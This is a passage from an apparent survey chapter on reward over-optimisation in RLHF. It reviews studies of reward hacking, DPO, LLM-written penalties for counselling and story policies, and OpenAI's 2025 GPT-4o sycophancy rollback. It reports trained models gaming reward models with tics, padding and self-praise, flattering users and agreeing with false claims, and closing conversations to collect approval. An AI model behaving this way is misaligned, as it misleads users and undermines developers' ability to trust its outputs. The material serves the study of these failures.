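A reward with an upper limit rules out this particular failure, since no response can then be overrated by thousands of points. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a simple version called Preference As Reward. It compares a response's score with the score of a reference response to the same prompt:

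bounded reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − reference score)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the policy's reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a labeller would prefer its response to the reference. A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.50. One that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, 4 points higher 0.98, and 6 points higher 0.998. Raising the lead from 0 to 2 points adds 0.38 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.02, so the policy gains little by pushing an already high score higher.

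Fu and colleagues used PPO to train a policy based on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. In place of a gold reward model, they used DeepSeek-V3, a much larger chat model, to judge how often the policy's responses beat those of the fine-tuned model it started from. This win rate fell as the raw reward rose, but held up through two passes over the prompts when the policy was trained on the bounded reward. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat responses, the bounded reward beat competing methods by at least 5 percentage points.

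Several other reward adjustments failed, including one that clipped the reward. The clipping limits followed the reward's running average, so they rose with it and set no fixed ceiling. Capping the raw reward at a constant helped, and so did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

Bounding doesn't correct any of the reward model's mistakes. The formula preserves the order of the responses to a prompt, so best-of-n sampling would pick the same response with or without it. In PPO, it shrinks the updates once scores are high, which delays reward hacking. Fu and colleagues call reward hacking unavoidable in a long enough run, and recommend the method because it lengthens the period in which developers can safely stop training. An algorithm that divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, could undo some of the benefit by widening the small gaps between rewards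 again.

### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to look for responses on which reward models disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same preference pairs, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. An ensemble like this can produce a single reward by taking the mean score, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation).

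If five reward models score one response at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all score another at 1.3, the mean favours the first response, 1.4 to 1.3, because of a single outlier. The lowest score favours the second, 1.3 to 0.9. The uncertainty-weighted score also favours the second, 1.3 to about 1.1, if it is the mean minus 0.5 times the variance.

The gold reward model in this study had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. To imitate disagreement between labellers, Coste and colleagues also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels wrong. With best-of-n sampling and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. In these tests, which went up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither of the two cautious rules led to over-optimisation, but taking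 the mean of the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing gold reward. With a single reward model, stopping it took a coefficient of 0.2, and performance fell considerably. The penalty did more here than end the run early, because the reward was already harder to exploit.

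An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. The noise in this study was random, and five models will often disagree because they fit random noise differently. If the labels consistently favoured long answers, all five would probably learn the same preference, and neither the minimum nor the variance would reveal it.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Since a reward model is least reliable on responses it has never seen, developers can periodically pause training, collect labels for the policy's latest responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting a run of total distance d into k equal rounds would raise the final gold reward by βd log k, if the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The second round would add 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

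Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round, they collected gold labels for pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, without picking out examples of reward hacking. After the first round, the gold reward dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences, though slight over-optimisation remained. Gains were small after the third round.

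Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since the last reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. But when Wolf and colleagues kept the dataset the same size by sampling from every round, the results were still much better than with a single round. Comparisons of recent responses therefore help even without more data.

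They also found that the policy should restart from the original fine-tuned model each round. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it often couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The estimate from Gao and colleagues' formula assumes this kind of continuous run. The experiment with restarts therefore doesn't confirm the formula, although both the estimate and the experiment show shrinking gains.

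### Training without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. The best known of these is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without sampling new responses. It treats the following quantity as a response's score and puts it into the Bradley–Terry loss:

implicit reward = β × (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the reference)

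Here β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, as in RLHF. Training raises the implicit reward of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, so the policy acts as its own reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the summaries beat those in the dataset. Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. The formula d(α − β log d) fitted them well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so these results don't determine the curve's exact shape.

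With a weak KL constraint, the policies did best after only a quarter of one pass through the preference pairs. Correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimisation, which suggests that the policies were exploiting other features too. The smallest policy over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, a method related to DPO. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policy size made hardly any difference. The two results are compatible because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

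### What a gold reward leaves out

The experiments differ in their stand-in for people and in what they optimise.

| Study | Policy parameters | Reward model parameters | Stand-in for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | 3 million to 3 billion | Reward model, 6 billion |
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | Reward model, 7 billion |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 1 to 6.9 billion | None | GPT-4 |
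| Wolf and colleagues | 410 million | 70 and 160 million | Reward model, 7 billion |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 billion | 2 billion | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 4 billion, not trained further | 0.6 to 4 billion | Reward model, 70 billion |

A gold reward model also makes mistakes. In the riddle about holes and water, it gave the correct answer, "A sponge", a reward of 0.48 and the wrong answer, a pothole, 0.55, so the experiment counted the wrong answer as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their curves measure the damage from imperfectly copying the labels, but not the damage from labels that don't reflect what people want. If labellers favour padded answers, a gold reward model trained on their choices will too, and a policy that learns to pad will appear to get better. The gold reward model and the smaller ones may make the same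 mistakes, since Gao and colleagues built all of them on GPT-3 models. Answer quality could then start to fall before the gold reward does.

The noise in these studies is also simpler than real disagreement. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, and Aouad and colleagues sampled some of theirs from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. People often disagree because their tastes differ or they read a prompt differently, and more data or a larger ensemble won't average those disagreements away.

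The largest policy in the table has about one-sixtieth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Aouad and colleagues used a much stronger gold reward model than the earlier studies, but they only selected and reweighted responses from an existing policy, so their result still needs testing in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that their curves might not hold for a policy that could.

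## Counselling replies and short stories: training on a reward model alone

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues looked for over-optimisation using reward models trained on real human preferences and a much larger policy than in the gold-reward experiments. The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a chat model released by the Chinese company Alibaba, with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. They trained it separately on counselling replies and short stories, which no program can score. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 responses per prompt.

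### The reward models and the outside measures

In the counselling task, the policy reads a conversation up to the patient's latest message and writes the next reply. The 10,000 prompts come from real conversations, and the reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples of clinical psychologists' preferences. It ranks 78.5% of its test pairs in the same order as the labels. The reward model is proprietary, and the conversations will stay private to protect the patients, so outsiders can't repeat this half of the work.

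The story half uses public prompts and a public reward model. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench* from stories posted on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, and treated the story with more upvotes in each pair as the preferred one. They only used pairs in which the preferred story was the newer one, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. The longer story was still the preferred one in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length gave no advantage. No story ran past 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

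Fein and colleagues' reward model agreed with the upvotes on 78% of held-out pairs, but it was a weaker guide to stories by language models. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed readers the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Readers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time, a small margin between the extremes of 64 stories. A weak reward model can still help when selection is mild, as in picking the best of 16 stories, which is a much weaker form of optimization than 200 steps of reinforcement learning. In *StoryAlign* (2026), picking the best of 16 with specially trained reward models led to higher scores on another writing benchmark.

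Baldo and colleagues measured story quality with EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, in which the policy writes 96 stories and a judge marks them on 22 criteria for a score out of 100. They measured counselling quality with *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from their own company, Sword Health. In it, one language model plays a patient with a detailed life story, the policy plays the counsellor, and a judge marks the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five axes, such as clinical accuracy and the relationship with the patient.

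Pombal and colleagues had their judge and four psychologists compare pairs of counselling models that had talked to the same simulated patient. The judge agreed with individual psychologists about which model had done better 56% to 77% of the time, about as often as the psychologists agreed with each other (53% to 76%). The psychologists found the simulated patients too open and too quick to accept suggestions. The benchmark leaves out crises such as imminent self-harm, and it can't show whether real patients would get better.

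### The reward rose while measured quality fell

Training on the reward model alone first improved both the counselling replies and the stories, then made them worse. The counselling replies' MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while their reward-model score kept rising. The stories' score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. The counselling decline is about as large as the gap between Claude 4.5 Sonnet (3.68) and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B (3.35) in Pombal and colleagues' tests, although those used a different judge and longer conversations.

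A peak score is the highest of many noisy measurements, so it probably slightly overstates how good the policy was. Averages over the last 50 steps are less noisy, and at 3.39 and 56.0 they are still well below the peaks. Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2 as the judge for both benchmarks. When two other models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, re-marked the counselling conversations, their scores also peaked early in the run and then fell, from 3.85 to 3.54 and from 3.90 to 3.36 respectively.

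The evidence on stories is thinner because it rests on one run and one judge. The paper reports no human ratings for either task, though such ratings might not have settled the matter. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis of 115 people who voted on the output of chat models. Their individual rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.04 with the combined ranking, or 0.43 when the rankings were computed another way.

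About half of the counselling decline came from one axis, which covers natural wording and the absence of repeated or formulaic phrases. The score on this axis fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 over the last 50 steps, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. The replies had also become longer, and the judge's instructions included guidelines on length. Most of the measured decline was therefore in the style of the replies, with less in their clinical judgement.

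### How one word reaches almost every response

The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. The stories converged on one theme, whatever the prompt asked for, and by the end of training almost all contained the word "galactic". Baldo and colleagues counted these patterns on prompts kept out of training.

Beginning a reply with "Okay" is a fault only when many replies do it, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that repetition.

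Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, planted an error in the reward to measure how fast such a habit can spread. They added half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The word appeared in 3% of responses at the start, still 3% after 40 steps, 19% after 70 and 95% after 100. In a second policy, which wrote out its reasoning before each answer, the share rose from 1% to 96% within 70 steps.

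The word's use rises slowly at first and then suddenly because advantages are calculated within each group of eight responses. When 3% of responses contain the word, only about a fifth of the groups include it, and the other groups do nothing to make it more likely. As the word spreads, training reinforces it in more groups, until every response contains it and the shared bonus cancels out. OpenAI's explanation of creature words in ChatGPT, discussed later, describes a similar spread in a product.

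Repetition also increased in text that the reward model never scored. The story policy reasons before it writes, and the share of its reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%. GRPO-style training reinforces the reasoning along with the story that follows it. Since the reward model learned from that forum's upvotes, recalling the forum may have helped the policy write higher-scoring stories, or the phrase may have been reinforced only because it happened to precede them. The paper's counts fit both explanations. Developers read a model's reasoning to monitor its behaviour, and repeated stock phrases could make the reasoning less useful for that purpose.

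Besides the verbal tic, some replies misread the patient. One patient said that meeting their wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream together had made them smile. The policy trained on the reward model alone treated this as the day the couple first met, asked what she had been like on their first date, and then offered to change the subject. Baldo and colleagues chose this example, so we can't infer from it how common such misreadings were.

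### Penalties written during training

Dynalize keeps the reward model and adds penalties for recurring flaws as they appear. Every five training steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 prompts. It also receives each rollout's reward-model score, whether that score is above or below the average for its prompt, and the penalties already in force. It is instructed to look for flaws in the high-scoring rollouts, since training already discourages the low-scoring ones. It then describes a flaw in a way that lets a judge check for it in a single response.

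A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts, and GLM 5.2 compares it with the existing list to catch duplicates. At most one new penalty enters the list at a time. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every rollout against the whole list. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled rollouts in a step triggers it. Training carries on while GLM 5.2 works, using the list as it stands. The reward for each response is

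training reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Each penalty subtracts 0.5, so a reply that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties ends up with 0.4, below a reply that scores 1.0 with no penalties. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 62% of labellers would prefer a reply with a 0.5 lead, and one penalty cancels that lead.

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Final | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
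|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the late average with Dynalize is higher than the best checkpoint without it, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would not have done as well. Scores with Dynalize still fell slightly after their peak, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not fully stop it. The last column shows how misleading the story reward model had become. Its scores imply that readers would prefer a story from the ordinary run to one from the Dynalize run about 78% of the time.

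GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged the benchmarks, so the policy might have learned to produce text that GLM 5.2 in particular scores highly. In counselling, the other two judges put Dynalize ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in the run, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2, which removes most of that concern. The concern remains for the stories, because only GLM 5.2 judged them.

The counselling run produced 20 penalties. They cover stacking several questions in one reply, offering the patient a menu of options, lecturing on psychology unprompted, and inserting dashes between nearly every clause. The 15 penalties for stories include stray Chinese characters in mid-sentence, villains who convert after one short speech, and stakes that grow to cosmic size, such as a sheep whose existence keeps a continent from destruction. Several concern stories of more than 2,000 or 2,500 words, and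 the reward model had not been trained on any that long. Balancing its training pairs for length may have removed the length bias among ordinary stories but left the scores unreliable for longer ones, which would match Gao and colleagues' explanation of over-optimisation.

Some penalties are harder to defend, such as the one for replies that spend three or more sentences restating the patient's words before asking a question. Counsellors deliberately restate what patients say, and the reward model that favoured this habit had learned from psychologists. GLM 5.2 may have identified an exaggeration of good practice, or its penalty may contradict the psychologists' judgement. Five of the 20 penalties concern unrequested explanations, despite the check for duplicates, so a reply could lose points more than once for the same paragraph.

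Dynalize also reacts late. A habit has to show up in the rollouts before GLM 5.2 can describe it, so "Okay" spread as fast as in the ordinary run until a penalty targeted it. Once all 16 stories for a prompt contain "galactic", a penalty on the word would cancel out too.

### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

A reward model that is given several replies in a row might detect that they all begin with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues tested this by letting the policy hold a conversation with a simulated patient for up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the policy's reward was the average of these scores. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. With Dynalize, MindEval scores stayed high, and some of the 13 penalties from this run, such as the one for stacked questions, match those from single replies.

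They also tried to repair the reward model by building about 15,000 new preference pairs from the rollouts of the Dynalize run. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and had a reward-model score in the top quarter, while the rejected response to the same prompt triggered at least one. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original data. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, almost the same as the old one's 78.48%, and a policy trained on it went through the same rise and fall.

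The paper describes the penalties found with the new reward model as mostly different from the earlier ones. One concerns sign-offs so short that they seem cold, such as the single word "Night.", which is nearly the opposite of the old problem. But stacked questions, menus of options and long restatements are on both lists, so the retraining seems to have introduced new weaknesses without fully removing the old ones.

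Baldo and colleagues retrained once, on new pairs that came from the old reward model's scores and the judge's verdicts, with no labels from a psychologist. This is a less favourable test than the one by Wolf and colleagues, who retrained four times, with fresh gold labels each time. Several rounds with fresh human labels might do better.

Baldo and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, which is a weakness of the main result. The two experiments also partly make up for this, because in counselling they saw the same decline three times under different conditions.

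### When training on a reward model keeps helping

Bhaskar and colleagues trained chat models on a reward model alone and got large gains. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from real chatbot conversations, with rewards from Skywork, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters. They compared versions that answered directly with versions that reasoned first. The reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B improved from −1.6 to 38.1 on WildBench, a chat benchmark that runs from −100 to 100, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 29.7% to 52.3%.

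The length of training explains only part of the contrast. Bhaskar and colleagues trained for 120 steps on about 61,000 scored responses, and Baldo and colleagues for 200 steps on about 102,000, but the counselling scores peaked early in the longer run. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that training on 8,000 prompts gave better chat scores than training on 2,000 or 4,000. However, they report benchmark scores only for finished runs, so a small decline towards the end of a run would not show.

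The choice of reward model made a large difference. The reasoning policy's average over three chat benchmarks rose from 11.5 to 35.4 with Skywork, to 39.0 with a newer version of Skywork, and to only 14.8 with ArmoRM. Razin and colleagues had used ArmoRM as their gold reward, so a model that stands in for human preference in one experiment can work poorly as a training reward in another. The story reward model, which was trained on one forum's upvotes of stories written by people, was probably easier to exploit than one built for general chat. Baldo and colleagues also started from a stronger policy, which had less to gain from ordinary improvements.

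Both teams used the same creative-writing benchmark but different judges. Bhaskar and colleagues' scores rose in six of eight comparisons and fell in the two that started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so training that improves chat can still make stories worse.

The measure of quality also matters, because bad habits became more common even in these successful runs. After training, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote 170 more words per response. The share of its responses that closed with an offer meant to keep the user talking rose by 23 percentage points, and the share containing self-praise, such as a claim to be comprehensive, rose by 22 points. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench score each response separately, so neither would penalise a phrase for recurring across responses. MindEval does have an axis for formulaic replies, and the counselling policy's score fell most on that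 axis.

IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response obeys simple instructions such as avoiding commas, revealed losses that did not appear on the chat benchmarks. Scores fell in seven of eight comparisons, and the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 56.0 to 36.4. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the losses to the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response followed such an instruction.

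They also ranked responses to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. The reasoning policy beat the version that answered directly in 62% of comparisons, which supports their main claim, though with 50 prompts the margin could be luck. The human ranking also favoured Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct over the direct version of the much smaller trained Llama-3.1-8B in 60% of comparisons, even though the smaller model scores higher on WildBench, at 33.2 to 16.3. The sample is again small, but this suggests that some of the gain on WildBench reflects the judge's preferences.

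A final experiment mixed in a rule-based reward. Half of the prompts were chat prompts, scored by the reward model, and half were maths problems, scored by an answer check. The table shows the results for the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training prompts | MATH-500 (maths) | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
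| Half chat, half maths | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Maths only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

The mixture kept almost all of the improvement in maths and most of the improvement on WildBench, but less than half of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2. All the runs had 120 steps, so the mixed run had only about half as much training on chat. The answer check applied only to the maths problems. The reward model was still the only source of reward on chat prompts, so the policy could exploit its errors there as before.

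## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: thumbs-up data as a reward

Bhaskar and colleagues gave each kind of prompt its own reward in their mixed training run. Developers can also combine several rewards for the same response. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up data from ChatGPT users, and withdrew the resulting model within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

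The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes. OpenAI gave no figures for how often such replies occurred, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a rare fault would have reached many people.

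### How a new reward can tip the balance

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

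An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the thumbs-up reward, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs-up reward 0.3, the honest reply has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering reply has the higher total, 0.70 to 0.60, although the primary reward still scores the honest reply higher.

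Two changes can also be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose another change narrows the honest reply's lead on the primary reward from 0.4 to 0.2. The honest reply still scores higher without the clicks, but adding them at a weight of 0.3 puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.04. Testing each change alone would not reveal the problem.

In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but "may have played a part" when combined with the others. The company published no ablation (a set of training runs that each leave out one change) and no reward weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI also said in its first account that it already used thumbs feedback to shape its models, so what was new in April may have been how that feedback entered the reward.

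OpenAI also said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but not broadly. The Decoder reported without this qualification that memory had made the effect stronger. Later evidence makes it plausible that memory contributed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The study added the profiles to models that were already trained, so the result applies to memory in use and not to its effect during training.

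### Who clicks, and when

Most users never rate an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) studied the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can leave on a message. About 0.1% of messages received one. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to close a conversation warmly. Users seldom gave a heart to a refusal, even when refusing was right, so a reward model trained on hearts sometimes penalised proper refusals.

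Thumbs-up clicks have similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of Meta's character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed it, so the reward model came to favour wordy answers over questions. Users also clicked thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common.

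The proportion of positive clicks also varied between uses such as romantic role play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict clicks from the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. GRPO compares replies within the same conversation, so it would cancel much of this error, but a bonus for flattery would remain when only some of the replies flatter the user.

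Users can also approve of conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. A classifier flagged those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Flagged interactions had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who want someone else to decide for them may also give high ratings to an assistant that does so.

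### Agreement that raters can't check

A user who believes something false has little reason to click thumbs-down when the model agrees. Independent labellers might do better, but they also approve false answers when they don't know enough to spot the error.

The first detailed evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the human choice on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, a response was more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's beliefs, but also if it was truthful. No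 single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Next, they collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for comment. The preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. The workers had less reason than the user to favour agreement, because they were judging somebody else's belief.

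The test was deliberately severe, since each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Ordinary training gave mixed results. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But choosing the best of up to 32 responses with the same preference model made it repeat those mistakes less often. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

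*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when agreeing replies are over-represented among the policy's highest-scoring responses, which could explain such differences. For example, if 20% of all replies endorse a false claim but 40% of the highest-scoring ones do, training will favour endorsement. This holds even if clumsy flattery scores so badly that agreeing replies score lower on average than corrections. In the paper's experiments, the reward's bias towards agreement predicted the direction in which the policy's behaviour changed.

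Agreement is often the right response, though, and counting how often the more agreeable response wins doesn't separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement. To distinguish them, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. Its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

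| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

These figures weaken the claim that people simply prefer flattery. Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user is right, and in Community Alignment the preference almost vanishes. Chatbot Arena is the exception. People there rate answers in their own conversations, as ChatGPT users do, and the preferred answers leaned most towards agreement when the user made an invalid moral claim. The datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so rating one's own conversations may not be the cause. Even if labelers favor agreement only when the user is right,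 a reward model trained on their labels may learn to reward agreement in general.

### Why the tests before launch looked good

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff tried the model by hand. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. The offline results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, which OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage.

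The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so the test gave little independent evidence about it. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

The Meta experiment with hearts shows how much user approval can differ from response quality. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards for helpfulness and safety. They varied only the weight of a third reward, the predicted chance that a user would give the response a heart. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

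| Weight of the heart reward | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

An A/B test that counted only hearts would have selected the last version. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the model began to end conversations unnecessarily. It answered one greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

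A more accurate reward model wouldn't have solved this problem, because hearts measured something other than helpfulness. Before the experiment, the reward model's average scores for ten other models had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts those models received from users. Training on it did produce more hearts, so its predictions remained useful.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good evaluation results and approval from users. It chose to launch, and later called that the wrong decision.

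OpenAI then changed its launch process so that problems with personality, reliability or deception can block a release based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try certain models early.

OpenAI does not promise in either account to stop using thumbs data as a reward. In the first, it says it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to turn into a reward. Han and colleagues found that users whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But they warn that retention is difficult to predict from individual responses. People may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

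### Using feedback more selectively

Nie and colleagues eventually kept user signals out of the reward for reinforcement learning. Their main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences. They used the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation only as additional scores when selecting responses for supervised fine-tuning. This selection is a milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning.

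Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (how many users engaged and how regularly) and 19.4% in depth (how much they engaged). User signals can't account for all of these gains, since annotators supplied the main reward and new features such as image generation also helped. Engagement is itself a measure of what users like, so flattery could raise it too.

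Version 12 was the main setback. On prompts from ordinary users, the reward model rated it better than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but on internal test conversations this win rate was only 43.7%. Engagement depth fell by 2.9% after release. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the chatbot to the kind of user conversations the reward model was built on, and they cite this failure as one reason for not using user signals as a direct reward. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and aims for a win rate of about 60%.

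Users' written replies contain more information than a click. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that some of this information is unavailable to a model that sees only the earlier conversation. In the study, a model revises responses either with the user's feedback or from the conversation alone.

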